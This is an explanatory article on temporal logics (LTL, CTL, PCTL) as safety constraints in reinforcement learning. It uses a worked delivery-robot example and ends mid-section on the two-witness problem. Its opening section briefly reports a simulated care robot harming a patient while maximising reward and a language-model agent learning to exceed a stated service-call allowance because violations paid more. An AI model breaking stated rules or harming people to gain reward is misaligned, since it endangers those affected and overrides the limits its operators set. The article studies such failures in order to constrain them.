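# Temporal logics as safety constraints in reinforcement learning: LTL, CTL and what PCTL cannot say about policies

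## What are policies, paths and temporal constraints?

Temporal logics are formal languages for describing how a system behaves over time, with statements such as "the robot never enters the ward" or "every request eventually gets an answer". Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. RL researchers use temporal logics to write safety constraints, which are requirements the agent must meet however much reward it could earn by breaking them. Three of the best-known temporal logics are linear temporal logic (LTL), whose formulas describe one run of a system at a time, computation tree logic (CTL), whose formulas describe the branching tree of possible runs, and probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which adds bounds on probability.

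Designers need such constraints because a reward rarely covers everything an agent must avoid. People who describe a task usually state the goal but leave open much of how it should be done. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares methods that use language models to write reward functions, reports an experiment in which a simulated care robot learned to scratch a patient's itch. The robot scored well on the benchmark's reward, but at one point it pressed the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

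Even an accurate reward can lead an agent to break rules. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, trained a small language-model agent on workflows in which it was allowed to call an outside service only up to a set allowance. The reward measured useful work correctly and the instructions stated the allowance, but extra calls produced extra work, so training increased both the agent's real output and its violations. On one task, 97.9% of attempts ended in a violation that earned more reward than any rule-abiding strategy could, although the rule and the reward conflicted in only a quarter of the training tasks.

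An obvious fix is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each violation. In Shen's experiments on 32 unseen tasks, this raised the share of attempts that finished the job without any violation from 53.1% to 89.1%. But Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that penalties don't guarantee safety, because an agent has to try actions to learn their consequences, and even a trained agent may keep choosing unsafe ones.

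A constraint in logic keeps the requirement separate from the reward. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe a home care robot that earns reward for getting three chores done quickly: a reminder to take medication, help with the shower, and breakfast. The household expects breakfast to follow the shower on most days, and medication to follow breakfast except on fasting days. Combining the mission and these expectations in one number would be hard, so Makarova and Abbas use the reward for the mission and a formula for the expectations. The agent then has to find the way of acting with the highest reward among those that satisfy the formula. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (2026) does the same for a self-driving car, with a reward for reaching the destination fast and a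 formula for the speed limit and the distance to other cars.

Such a formula might constrain a single drive, one trained agent over all its drives, or anything that any agent could do on that road. Telling these apart requires a model of the environment and a separate description of the agent.

### Markov decision processes and policies

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, including an initial state, a set of actions available in each state, and a probability distribution over the next state for each state and action. In RL it also has a reward. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, divide each step of an MDP into two parts. First an action is selected, then the next state is drawn at random from the distribution for the current state and that action. The MDP specifies this distribution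 but not how the action is selected.

Their example is a system that can attempt a task in two ways. A safe procedure succeeds with probability 0.3 and otherwise returns the system to the start. A risky procedure succeeds with probability 0.5 and otherwise ends in complete failure. The MDP alone doesn't determine the probability of complete failure on the first attempt, because it doesn't specify how often the system chooses the risky procedure.

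A policy is a rule for picking actions, also called a scheduler, strategy, adversary or controller. It is deterministic if it picks one definite action each time, and randomised if it may draw the action from a probability distribution. It is memoryless if it looks only at the current state, and history-dependent if it may use everything that has happened so far. Forejt and colleagues work through a policy that is both randomised and history-dependent. On the first attempt it takes the risky procedure with probability 0.4 and the safe one with probability 0.6, and on every later attempt it takes the safe one. The first attempt therefore ends in complete failure with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, returns to the start with probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and succeeds with the remaining probability of 0.38. The policy needs only one bit of memory, to record whether it has made its first attempt.

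Once a policy is in place, nothing but chance remains. The result is the induced Markov chain, a system with states and transition probabilities and no actions left to choose. For a memoryless policy π, *RECREG* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, gives its transition probabilities as

P_π(s′ | s) = Σ_a π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a).

In words, the chance of moving from s to s′ is the average of the chances of that move under each action, weighted by how often the policy picks that action. A history-dependent policy may act differently on two visits to the same state, so its chain needs more states. Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2025), in *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems*, use each finite history as a state, which makes the chain infinite. If the policy needs only finitely many bits of memory, as in the example above, a finite chain is enough.

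Ohlmann and colleagues allow policies to use randomness and memory, while Makarova and Abbas consider only deterministic, memoryless policies. Both groups agree, and Makarova and Abbas state plainly, that one can compute the probability that a temporal property holds in a Markov chain, but that in an MDP this probability is undefined until a policy determines the actions. Without choosing a policy, one can still compute the maximum and minimum probability over all policies.

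### Paths, labels and temporal operators

A path is one infinite run of the system, written as the sequence of states it passes through. Probabilities are assigned to sets of paths. The probability that a run begins with a given finite sequence of states is the product of the transition probabilities along that sequence, and these values can be extended to more complicated sets of paths. A single infinite path often has probability 0. In a three-state chain that Forejt and colleagues use, the path that cycles through the three states in order forever has probability 0, but the system eventually visits the third state with probability 1.

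Formulas refer to states by means of labels. A label is a plain fact such as "crash" or "goal" that is true in some states and false in others, and the designer decides which labels each state carries. Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, calls labels the only channel through which a specification can refer to what happens inside the MDP. The designer's choice of labels therefore limits what any formula can express. If no label records the action, a formula over labels cannot distinguish two runs that pass through the same states by different actions. (Forejt and colleagues write the actions into the path as well, which lets them state properties of the action sequence separately.)

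Four temporal operators turn labels into statements about a path. Here a and b stand for labels or combinations of labels built with ¬ ("not") and ∧ ("and"). The definitions follow *The P operator*, a page in the manual for PRISM, a program that checks probabilistic models against formulas.

- X a, "next a": a is true in the second state of the path.
- G a, "always a": a is true in every state of the path.
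- F a, "eventually a": a is true in at least one state of the path, the first one included.
- a U b, "a until b": b is true in some state of the path, and a is true in every state before it.

*Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) applies temporal constraints to an agent in a grid with bombs. The formula G ¬bomb requires the agent never to step on a bomb. An agent could satisfy it by standing still, so a second formula, G ¬bomb ∧ F goal, also requires it to reach the goal. In that grid, (¬bomb) U goal is equivalent to the second formula because the run stops at the goal and the goal is not a bomb. If the run continued, (¬bomb) U goal would allow the agent to step on a bomb after reaching the goal, while G ¬bomb ∧ F goal would still forbid it.

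Operators can also be combined. Bacchiani studies an agent that crosses a frozen lake under the formula F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G (act → F reset), where the arrow means "if ... then". The last part requires that whenever "act" is true, "reset" is true then or later. A path that reaches "act" and then "reset" satisfies this part, and so does a path that avoids "act" altogether. Someone who knows only that the formula holds therefore cannot tell whether the agent reached "act".

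Training episodes end, but paths in the standard definition are infinite. Bacchiani uses a version of the logic for finite runs, in which "next" is false at the last step because no next state exists. The other common solution is to have a final state lead back to itself with probability 1, so the run stays there forever. The example below uses this second solution.

Work throughout this literature enforces such constraints with a shield, a run-time component that blocks or replaces an agent's actions so that the constraints hold. A shield uses a model of the environment to determine which actions to allow, so it cannot protect against a danger that the model leaves out.

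### The delivery robot

A delivery robot starts in state s0, where it has two actions. "Fast" delivers the parcel with probability 0.9 and crashes with probability 0.1. "Slow" delivers it with probability 0.6 and stalls safely with probability 0.4. All three outcomes are final. The states after s0 have the labels "delivered", "crash" and "stalled", and no label records which action the robot took.

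Only three paths are possible, because the robot moves from s0 to one of the three outcomes and stays there. The path that ends in delivery satisfies both F delivered and G ¬crash. The crash path satisfies neither. The stalled path satisfies G ¬crash but not F delivered. It also fails (¬crash) U delivered, because "until" requires the delivery to happen.

Every policy for this robot comes down to one number, the probability x with which it picks "fast". Memory makes no difference, because the robot chooses once, in s0, with no earlier history to look back on. Averaging over the two actions gives a delivery probability of

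0.9x + 0.6(1 − x) = 0.6 + 0.3x.

Only "fast" can crash, so the probability of a crash is 0.1x and the probability of no crash is 1 − 0.1x.

| Policy | Delivered | Crash | Stalled | No crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "fast" (x = 1) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Always "slow" (x = 0) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| "Fast" with probability x | 0.6 + 0.3x | 0.1x | 0.4 − 0.4x | 1 − 0.1x |

The two deterministic policies give the extreme values. The same holds well beyond this robot. Pranger (2025) notes in *Probabilistic Model Checking* that deterministic policies without memory are enough when the question is only whether the system ever reaches a certain set of states.

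Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 for a delivery and nothing otherwise. It will learn to always pick "fast". If its owner then limits the probability of a crash to 5%, the robot must satisfy 0.1x ≤ 0.05, which means x ≤ 0.5. The best policy within this limit picks "fast" with probability 0.5 and delivers with probability 0.75. If the owner allows only deterministic policies, only "slow" meets the limit, and the delivery probability falls to 0.6.

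If a crash subtracts a penalty c from the reward, the expected reward is 0.6 + (0.3 − 0.1c)x, which is linear in x. The best policy is always "fast" when c is below 3 and always "slow" when c is above 3. When c is exactly 3, all policies have the same expected reward. No penalty makes the coin toss (x = 0.5) the single best policy, so the owner has to state the 5% limit separately.

The constraint "the probability of a crash is at most 5%" is ambiguous, though, unless it specifies which policies it applies to. The crash probability, 0.1x, depends on x, and the MDP alone gives only a range from 0 to 0.1. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) calls an individual policy safe when the chain it induces keeps the probability of a bad state within the threshold. By that standard, the coin toss passes and always picking "fast" fails. PRISM interprets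 a probability bound on an MDP as a condition on all policies at once, so the robot fails the 5% limit even if its owner has programmed it to pick "slow" every time.

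## What can LTL and CTL say about an agent, and what can they not?

The 5% crash limit was ambiguous because it didn't specify which policies it covered. LTL and CTL contain no probabilities, but there is a related question about which possible runs their formulas cover. Computer scientists designed both logics for checking programs, where a formula usually covered all runs. With an agent the answer is less obvious, since some runs come from its own choices and others from luck.

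### LTL

Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, proposed temporal logic as a way to verify programs, including concurrent ones and those, such as operating systems, that are not supposed to halt. He treated an execution as a sequence of states and focused on two kinds of requirement. An invariant must hold in every state of every execution, for example that two programs are never in their critical sections at the same time. An eventuality requires that whenever one situation arises, another eventually follows, for example that an operating system grants every request it receives.

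Pnueli used only the operators F and G. Today's standard LTL also has X and U, and its formulas follow the rule

φ ::= true | a | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | X φ | φ U φ

where a is any label. F φ is short for true U φ, and G φ is short for ¬F ¬φ. The operators keep their meanings, but since the rule is recursive, they can now apply to whole formulas as well as to labels. A label on its own is true of a path if the first state carries it. Write πⁱ for the rest of a path π from its i-th state on, with π⁰ = π. Then π satisfies X φ if π¹ satisfies φ, and it satisfies φ U ψ if some πⁱ satisfies ψ and every πʲ with j < i satisfies φ.

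The order of nested operators matters. G F base means that the robot visits its base infinitely often. F G base means that it eventually stays at base forever. A robot that shuttles forever between base and ward satisfies G F base but not F G base.

A system satisfies an LTL formula if all paths from its initial state do. The simplest safety example is G ¬crash. The delivery robot could avoid crashing by always picking "slow", but it still does not satisfy the formula because one of its three paths ends in a crash.

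### CTL

In CTL the words "all paths" and "some path" become part of the formula. Clarke and Emerson (1982), in *Design and synthesis of synchronization skeletons using branching time temporal logic*, introduced the logic in a paper for a 1981 workshop. Emerson and Halpern (1985), in *Decision Procedures and Expressiveness in the Temporal Logic of Branching Time*, define it with two types of formula, state formulas Φ and path formulas ψ. A compact version of their rules is

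Φ ::= true | a | ¬Φ | Φ ∧ Φ | E ψ | A ψ

ψ ::= X Φ | Φ U Φ

A state satisfies E ψ if at least one path starting there satisfies ψ, and it satisfies A ψ if every such path does. Path formulas have the same meaning as in LTL. The remaining combinations are abbreviations: EF Φ for E (true U Φ), AF Φ for A (true U Φ), AG Φ for ¬EF ¬Φ, and EG Φ for ¬AF ¬Φ. Every temporal operator in CTL therefore comes directly after an E or an A. This restriction is the main difference from LTL, where temporal operators can follow one another freely.

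The CTL formula AG ¬crash is equivalent to the LTL formula G ¬crash. In the delivery robot's initial state, AG ¬crash is false and EF crash is true. AF delivered is false because the robot might stall or crash. EG ¬crash is true because at least one path never reaches a crash.

CTL is easy to check by computer. Emerson and Halpern note that EF Φ is equivalent to Φ ∨ EX EF Φ, so a state can reach Φ if Φ already holds there or if one of its successors can reach Φ. A program can therefore start from the states where Φ holds and keep adding predecessors until it finds no new states. This takes time proportional to the size of the system and the length of the formula. The known methods for LTL take time exponential in the length of the formula in the worst case.

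### A way back to base

Suppose the robot can roll down a ramp that it cannot climb. It may be undamaged at the bottom, so G ¬crash still holds, but it has made a mistake it cannot undo. Its owner could rule this out with AG EF base, which requires that every state the robot can reach has some path back to base. The robot never has to return, as long as a way back always exists. *Temporal logic, CTL* (Tripakis, 2019) gives two general system requirements of this form, that "it is possible to recover from any fault" and that every reachable state has a path back to the initial state.

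The nearest LTL formula, G F base, is too strong. Randour points out in *Computation tree logic* that a formula of this form requires every path to keep returning, when returning only had to stay possible.

No other LTL formula works either. Gordon proves this in his lecture slides with a two-state system. In the robot example, the states are "field" and "base". A robot in the field can stay there or drive to base, and once at base it stays there, so AG EF base is true. If the road is closed, a robot in the field can only stay there, and AG EF base becomes false. But the one remaining path, on which the robot stays in the field forever, was already a path of the original system. Any LTL formula that was true of all the original paths is therefore still true, so no LTL formula can be true with the road open and false with it closed.

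The same example shows why no single run can prove that AG EF base holds. A run records only where the robot went, not the roads it could have taken. The run that stays in the field forever looks the same whether the road is open or closed. A run in which the robot comes home is better evidence, but only about the states it passed through. The robot might still be able to reach a ramp it didn't take.

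Gordon's argument applies to shields, because a shield that blocks actions removes paths from the system. If the shield leaves at least one action in every state, any LTL formula that was true of all paths remains true. But AG EF base can become false, because the shield might block the only action that leads back to base. A designer who needs this property has to check the system again with the shield in place.

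### Settling down for good

LTL can also express properties that CTL cannot. The standard example is F G p, "eventually always p". Suppose p means "docked" and a robot starts in its dock. It may stay there, or leave for one trip and then park in a second dock forever. Every path satisfies F G docked, since the robot either never leaves the first dock or ends up in the second.

The obvious CTL translation of F G docked is AF AG docked, which is false here. It requires every path to reach a state from which all further paths stay docked. A robot that stays at the first dock forever never reaches such a state, because it could still leave at any time. F G docked requires only that the robot eventually stays docked forever, not that leaving becomes impossible.

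Emerson and Halpern (1986) proved in *“Sometimes” and “Not Never” Revisited* that no CTL formula is equivalent to F G docked. For every number n they construct two systems, which can be described as robots that are alternately out and docked. The limited robot starts on a trip and can make at most n trips in total. It can stay docked for any length of time between trips and must stay docked after the last one, so all its paths satisfy F G docked. The unlimited robot is the same except that after its first trip it can also go back and repeat that trip without limit. It therefore has a path on which it goes out infinitely often, which violates F G docked.

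Emerson and Halpern show by induction that a CTL formula of length n or less is either true of both robots at the start or false of both. Every formula has a finite length, so for a large enough n it gives the wrong answer for one robot in the pair. Therefore, no CTL formula is equivalent to F G docked.

### CTL*

The same paper defines CTL*, a logic that contains both LTL and CTL. In CTL*, E or A can stand in front of any LTL formula, and the result can be part of a larger formula. A F G docked and AG EF base are both CTL* formulas. Browne, Clarke and Grümberg (1988) proved that if some CTL* formula is true of one finite system and false of another, then so is some CTL formula. This is consistent with the result about F G docked, because the CTL formula can differ for each pair of systems. For the robots with n trips, it has to get longer as n grows.

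Emerson and Halpern wrote in reply to Leslie Lamport, who had compared two simple logics and concluded that linear time was better for reasoning about concurrent programs. They agree that linear time is generally adequate for verifying an existing program, because the properties of interest usually concern all its executions. But they think a designer sometimes needs to require that alternatives exist. For example, a process that waits for characters from a keyboard should be able to wait forever, and also be able to receive a character and handle it. A linear formula can require that on every path the process either waits forever or eventually handles a character. A degenerate program that always handles a character would satisfy that formula, even though it could never wait forever.

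Being able to state possibilities probably matters more for agents than for most programs. AG EF base requires that the agent always keep open the option of reaching base, and a linear formula over all paths cannot express this.

### The probability of an LTL formula

Most work on LTL in MDPs concerns the probability that a path satisfies a formula φ under a policy π, written Pr^π(φ), rather than whether all paths satisfy φ. The constraint Pr^π(G ¬crash) ≥ 0.95 is a condition on the single policy π. Both π and the threshold 0.95 are specified outside the LTL formula, which is only G ¬crash. If no policy is given, one computes the maximum or minimum probability over all policies, which is easy to do by hand for the delivery robot.

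For larger MDPs and longer formulas, the standard method reduces the question to one about reaching certain states. It first translates the formula into a deterministic automaton, which has finitely many memory states, reads the labels along a path and updates its memory at each step. For F left ∧ F right, which requires a robot to visit both a left room and a right room, the memory only has to record which rooms the robot has visited. The automaton accepts the path once it has recorded both.

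A finite part of a path cannot determine whether the whole path satisfies a formula such as F G docked, so the formula's automaton accepts or rejects a path according to which memory states keep recurring. A common form of this rule, the Rabin condition, is a list of pairs (B, C) of sets of memory states. The automaton accepts a path if, for at least one pair, the memory is in B only finitely often and in C infinitely often. In the worst case, the number of memory states is doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

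The automaton and the MDP then run together as a larger MDP, the product. Each of its states is a pair (s, q) of an MDP state s and a memory state q. The actions are those of the original MDP, and their probabilities are

P((s′, q′) | (s, q), a) = P(s′ | s, a) if the automaton moves from memory state q to q′ when it reads the labels of s′, and 0 otherwise.

Each state of the product records the relevant part of the history. Suppose the robot is in a corridor between the two rooms and returns to the corridor after every visit. A deterministic memoryless policy always goes through the same door, so F left ∧ F right has probability 0. In the product, the robot is in a different state after it has visited the left room, so a memoryless policy can send it left first and then right, and the formula has probability 1. Such a policy corresponds to a policy with finite memory in the original MDP.

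The last step is to find the parts of the product where the agent can satisfy the formula by staying there. An end component is a set of states, with a selection of actions for each, such that an agent using only those actions never leaves the set and can get from every state to every other. Under any policy, the states and actions that recur forever form an end component with probability 1. Under the Rabin condition, an end component is accepting if, for some pair (B, C), it contains no memory state from B and at least one from C. An agent that reaches an accepting end component can stay inside and visit all of its states infinitely often, which satisfies the formula with probability 1. The maximum probability of satisfying the formula is therefore the maximum probability of reaching an accepting end component.

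Let x(s, q) be this maximum from the state (s, q). It equals 1 in accepting end components and 0 in states that cannot reach one. Everywhere else it satisfies

x(s, q) = max_a Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) · x(s′, q′),

with q′ the next memory state as before. Linear programming solves these equations, and the best actions make up an optimal policy. The minimum probability of φ needs no separate method, because it is 1 minus the maximum probability of ¬φ. All this assumes that the transition probabilities are known, and learning to satisfy a formula from samples alone is a harder problem.

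### Choice and luck in CTL

Whether a CTL formula holds in an MDP depends only on the MDP's labels and its transition graph, which has an arrow from one state to another if some action can lead there with positive probability. The graph doesn't show how large those probabilities are or which arrows belong to the same action.

Suppose a one-button robot has only the action "go", which delivers the parcel with probability 0.75, crashes with probability 0.05 and stalls with probability 0.2. The delivery robot has the same probabilities when it tosses a coin between "fast" and "slow". Both systems have the same labels and the same arrows, which lead from the initial state to "delivered", "crash" and "stalled", and from each of those states back to itself. Every CTL or CTL* formula is therefore true of both robots or false of both.

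| Statement about the initial state | Delivery robot | One-button robot |
|---|---|---|
| EF crash | true | true |
| EG ¬crash | true | true |
| AG ¬crash | false | false |
| Maximum probability of G ¬crash | 1 | 0.95 |
| Some action surely avoids a crash | true | false |

The difference between these robots matters for a safety constraint because the owner of the delivery robot can prevent crashes by telling it to pick "slow", while the owner of the one-button robot can only leave it switched off. EG ¬crash doesn't separate them, because it is also true of the one-button robot, where "go" might not lead to a crash.

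Chatterjee, Chmelík and Daca (2014), in *CEGAR for Qualitative Analysis of Probabilistic Systems*, treat an MDP as a game in which the agent picks the actions and an opponent picks the outcomes that chance would otherwise decide. They distinguish what the agent can force, whatever the opponent does, from what the two can bring about together. They observe that a formula using only the second, cooperative notion coincides with a CTL formula about the existence of paths. So in CTL, "some path" means that the property holds if the agent chooses suitably and is also lucky, while "all paths" means that it holds whatever the agent chooses and however chance turns out.

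The maximum probability of G ¬crash does distinguish the two robots, because it depends on which outcomes belong to which action. In a finite MDP, a maximum of 1 for G ¬crash also means that the agent can surely avoid a crash, since any path that crashes does so after finitely many steps, and those steps together have a positive probability. For F delivered, probability 1 is weaker than certainty. A robot that retries after every failure, and succeeds each time with probability 0.3, delivers with probability 1, although there is a path on which it fails forever.

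A modeller can partly repair CTL by changing the graph. Chatterjee and colleagues use MDPs with separate states for the agent's choices and for chance. In a model like this, the delivery robot first moves to a state "fast chosen" or "slow chosen", and chance then determines the outcome. The formula EX AX ¬crash is now true of the delivery robot, because no next state after "slow chosen" is a crash, but it is false of the one-button robot. Each EX AX covers only one decision, however. Stating that the robot can avoid a crash over ten decisions takes ten nested copies, and no fixed number of copies covers an unlimited run.

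On the original graph, EX safe means that some action has at least one safe outcome, and AX safe means that every action has only safe outcomes. A safety constraint often needs a combination of the two: there is an action after which all outcomes are safe. In symbols, a state s has this property if

∃a ∀s′ (P(s′ | s, a) > 0 → s′ is safe).

CTL has no operator for it, but alternating-time logic has one. Algorithms for safety games apply the same condition repeatedly to find the states from which an agent can stay safe forever.

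## Why can a PCTL formula not pick out one policy?

PCTL, unlike CTL, accounts for how likely a crash is. It replaces "some path" and "all paths" with probability bounds such as "with probability at least 0.95". On a Markov chain, such a bound can express the 5% crash limit that the delivery robot's owner needs, but on an MDP each bound covers all policies, and PCTL has no way to make two bounds refer to the same policy.

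### PCTL on a Markov chain

Hansson and Jonsson (1994) introduced PCTL in *A Logic for Reasoning about Time and Reliability*, for systems that contain chance but no open choices. Like CTL, it has state formulas Φ and path formulas ψ:

Φ ::= true | a | ¬Φ | Φ ∧ Φ | P⋈p(ψ)

ψ ::= X Φ | Φ U Φ | Φ U≤k Φ

Here ⋈ stands for <, ≤, ≥ or >, p is a number from 0 to 1, and k is a whole number of steps. The new path operator, bounded until, is written Φ₁ U≤k Φ₂ and is true of a path if Φ₂ holds within k steps and Φ₁ holds at every earlier step. F Φ has the same meaning as before. The grammar has no G, but P≥0.95(G ¬crash) is short for P≤0.05(F crash).

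A state of a Markov chain satisfies P⋈p(ψ) if the total probability of the paths that start there and satisfy ψ meets the bound. For example, the delivery robot that tosses a coin between "fast" and "slow" delivers with probability 0.75, so in the initial state of its chain P≥0.8(F delivered) is false and P<0.8(F delivered) is true. Exactly one of these two formulas is true in any state of a chain, because there is only one probability to compare with 0.8.

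### PCTL on an MDP

Bianco and de Alfaro (1995), in *Model checking of probabilistic and nondeterministic systems*, extended PCTL to systems that also contain open choices. They did the same for PCTL*, which allows any combination of temporal operators inside P, as CTL* does after E and A. Since ψ has no probability in an MDP without a policy, the definition has to cover policies in some way. The standard one is

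s satisfies P⋈p(ψ) if Pr^π_s(ψ) ⋈ p for every policy π,

where Pr^π_s(ψ) is the probability, under π, that a path from s satisfies ψ. This is the universal reading. The fixed-policy reading instead gives the formula its ordinary meaning on the Markov chain induced by one policy.

The delivery robot delivers with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, depending on its policy. Under the universal reading, P≥0.8(F delivered) is false because always picking "slow" achieves only 0.6. But P<0.8(F delivered) is also false, because always picking "fast" achieves 0.9. The two formulas are therefore no longer negations of each other.

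The universal reading suits the problems that verification researchers first had in mind. Forejt and colleagues list three common reasons to leave choices open in a model: the environment's behaviour is unknown, components run in parallel and may take their steps in any order, or the modeller has not specified parts of the system. In all three cases nobody can promise that the choices will turn out well, so an engineer wants a guarantee that holds however the choices are made. Forejt and colleagues mention control as an alternative use, in which the open choices are the ways a controller can influence the system. Reinforcement learning fits this use, because the agent makes the choices and the designer hopes to find a good way of making them.

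A guarantee that covers every policy is useful while an agent is still learning. If P≤0.05(F crash) is true of an MDP, no policy has a crash probability above 0.05, so the agent can explore with any policy and stay within the limit. But a single policy that exceeds the limit makes the formula false, even if the agent would never adopt it.

The definition of PCTL in Forejt and colleagues' tutorial has a parameter for the class of policies, which users normally set to include all policies. Restricting the class to a single memoryless policy gives the fixed-policy reading. But the user makes this choice outside the formula, and it applies to every P operator in the formula.

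### How a program checks a formula

A model checker, a program that decides whether a formula is true of a model, evaluates a PCTL formula from the inside out, starting with the labels and finding the set of states that satisfy each part. Negation and conjunction need only simple set operations. For a part of the form P⋈p(ψ), the program computes, for each state, the minimum probability of ψ over all policies if the bound is ≥ or >, and the maximum if it is ≤ or <. If that value meets the bound, so does the probability under every policy.

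For strict bounds, this step also requires some policy to attain the minimum probability and some policy to attain the maximum. Otherwise, the probabilities could get arbitrarily close to 0.8 without reaching it, and P<0.8(ψ) would be true although the limiting value 0.8 is not below 0.8. Ummels and Baier (2013), in *Computing Quantiles in Markov Reward Models*, note that such policies always exist in a finite MDP, even for the path formulas of PCTL*.

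"Next" takes a single calculation per action. To handle Φ₁ U Φ₂, the program turns every state that satisfies neither part into a dead end, and the question becomes how likely the system is to reach a state that satisfies Φ₂. Let x(s) be the minimum probability of reaching such a target from s. It equals 1 in target states and 0 in states from which some policy is certain to miss the target. Everywhere else, the equation has the same form as the one for LTL, with min in place of max:

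x(s) = min_a Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) · x(s′).

Linear programming solves these equations by maximising the sum of all x(s), subject to x(s) ≤ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) · x(s′) for every action a. For the delivery robot, this leaves two constraints on the initial state, x(s0) ≤ 0.9 from "fast" and x(s0) ≤ 0.6 from "slow". The largest value that satisfies both is 0.6, which is less than 0.8, so P≥0.8(F delivered) is false.

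Linear programming gives exact answers but is too slow for large models, and value iteration scales better. Value iteration starts with 1 for the target states and 0 for all others, then repeatedly inserts the current values into the right-hand side of the equation. After n rounds, x(s) is the minimum probability of reaching the target within n steps. Replacing min with max gives the maximum probability. Forejt and colleagues timed these methods on models with up to 1.87 million states, all too large for linear programming. A variant of value iteration that uses each new value immediately took between 0.14 seconds and about five and a half minutes.

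Programs usually stop when the values barely change from one round to the next, which doesn't guarantee that the values are close to the true answer. Forejt and colleagues demonstrate this with a variant of their system with two procedures. The safe procedure succeeds with probability 0.3, returns to the start with probability 0.6 and fails for good with probability 0.1. The risky one succeeds with probability 0.5 and otherwise fails for good. Always using the safe procedure gives the maximum probability of eventual success, 0.75. Value iteration with a stopping threshold of 0.001 gives 0.74849.

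An error of 0.0015 can reverse the result of a check. P<0.75(F success) is false for this system, but a program that used 0.74849 would report it as true. A safety constraint that sets an upper limit on the probability of a crash depends on the maximum crash probability. Value iteration approaches this maximum from below, so a program may approve a system that slightly exceeds the limit.

Jansen's lecture slides, *Model checking PCTL on MDPs*, add a second sequence that starts at 1 and decreases, so that the true value lies between the two. This works if the equations have only one solution. For maximum probabilities they can have several, and the smallest is the correct one. Suppose the delivery robot also has an action "wait", which leaves it in its initial state. Its maximum delivery probability is still 0.9, but the equation is now x = max(x, 0.9, 0.6), and x = 1 also solves it. The second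 sequence would stay at 1 unless the program removed the waiting loop first.

The whole procedure takes time polynomial in the size of the MDP and linear in the length of the formula. PCTL doesn't need the large automata that LTL does, because each P operator applies to only one temporal operator, whose arguments the procedure has already evaluated.

### Why the extremes need no memory

Deterministic memoryless policies are enough to maximize or minimize the probability of reaching a set of states, and therefore also of satisfying a single unbounded until. Memory doesn't help because the probability of reaching the target from a state depends only on that state and on what the agent does from then on, so the best action is the same on every visit. Randomness doesn't help either, because choosing randomly between actions gives an average of their values, which is never above the largest or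 below the smallest.

A policy that picks an action with the maximum value in every state may not achieve the maximum probability. For the robot with the extra action, "wait" has the same value as "fast" at every step, because the robot can still deliver with probability 0.9 after waiting. But a robot that always waits never delivers. Forejt and colleagues avoid this by building the policy during value iteration and changing a state's action only when the change strictly increases the probability.

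A deadline can make memory necessary. In an example from Jansen's slides, an agent in state s has three steps to reach a goal and can choose between two actions. The first reaches the goal with probability 1/4, and the second leads to state t with probability 1/2. Otherwise, either action leads to permanent failure. From t, the agent reaches the goal or returns to s, each with probability 1/2.

An agent that always takes the direct action succeeds with probability 1/4. One that always goes through t also succeeds with probability 1/4, because after a return to s it has only one step left, which is not enough for the detour. The best policy is to go through t first and take the direct action after a return to s. This succeeds with probability 1/4 + 1/4 · 1/4 = 5/16. The agent has to know how many steps are left, but nothing else about the past. Without the deadline, always going through t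 achieves the maximum probability, 1/3, and needs no memory.

### What negation adds

PCTL can still express that a good policy exists under the universal reading. The formula ¬P<0.8(F delivered) means that not every policy delivers with probability below 0.8, so some policy delivers with probability at least 0.8. This is true of the delivery robot because its maximum delivery probability is 0.9.

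Ummels and Baier write ∃P≥0.8 for this negated form and ∀P for the standard operator. They treat the two as equals because they find many properties of MDPs more natural to express with ∃P. Jansen's slides also give an "all policies" and a "some policy" version of each bound, and Jansen notes that authors often keep only the "all" version. That version is enough, since negation turns one into the other.

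| Formula | Meaning on an MDP | Value to compare | Delivery robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| P≥0.8(F delivered) | every policy delivers with at least 0.8 | minimum, 0.6 | false |
| P<0.8(F delivered) | every policy delivers with less than 0.8 | maximum, 0.9 | false |
| ¬P<0.8(F delivered) | some policy delivers with at least 0.8 | maximum, 0.9 | true |
| ¬P≥0.8(F delivered) | some policy delivers with less than 0.8 | minimum, 0.6 | true |

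The robot's owner can therefore ask whether any policy meets the 5% crash limit. The formula is ¬P>0.05(F crash), and it is true because a robot that always picks "slow" never crashes. The model checker can also output a policy with the lowest possible crash probability, but the formula doesn't identify one.

Negation can even express that some policy meets two bounds on the same event. Suppose the owner wants a policy that delivers with probability exactly 0.75. The formula ¬P<0.75(F delivered) ∧ ¬P>0.75(F delivered) requires one policy that delivers with probability at least 0.75 and one, possibly different, that delivers with probability at most 0.75. If the agent picks one of the two at random at the start, with the right weights, and follows it throughout, it delivers with probability exactly 0.75.

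This argument assumes that policies may use randomness and memory. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Nondeterminism* (Ábrahám, Bartocci et al., 2020) gives an example that needs both. An agent can either move to a goal, which always succeeds, or stay put. To reach the goal with probability exactly 0.5, it has to toss a coin once and remember the result. If it tossed the coin again at every step, it would eventually move, so it would reach the goal with probability 1. The delivery robot makes only one choice, so it needs no memory, but it needs randomness because its two deterministic policies deliver with probability 0.6 and 0.9.

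### The two-witness problem

With bounds on two different events, the trick fails. Suppose the owner wants a policy that delivers with probability at least 0.8 and avoids a crash with probability at least 0.95. The obvious formula is

¬P<0.8(F delivered) ∧ ¬P<0.95(G ¬crash).

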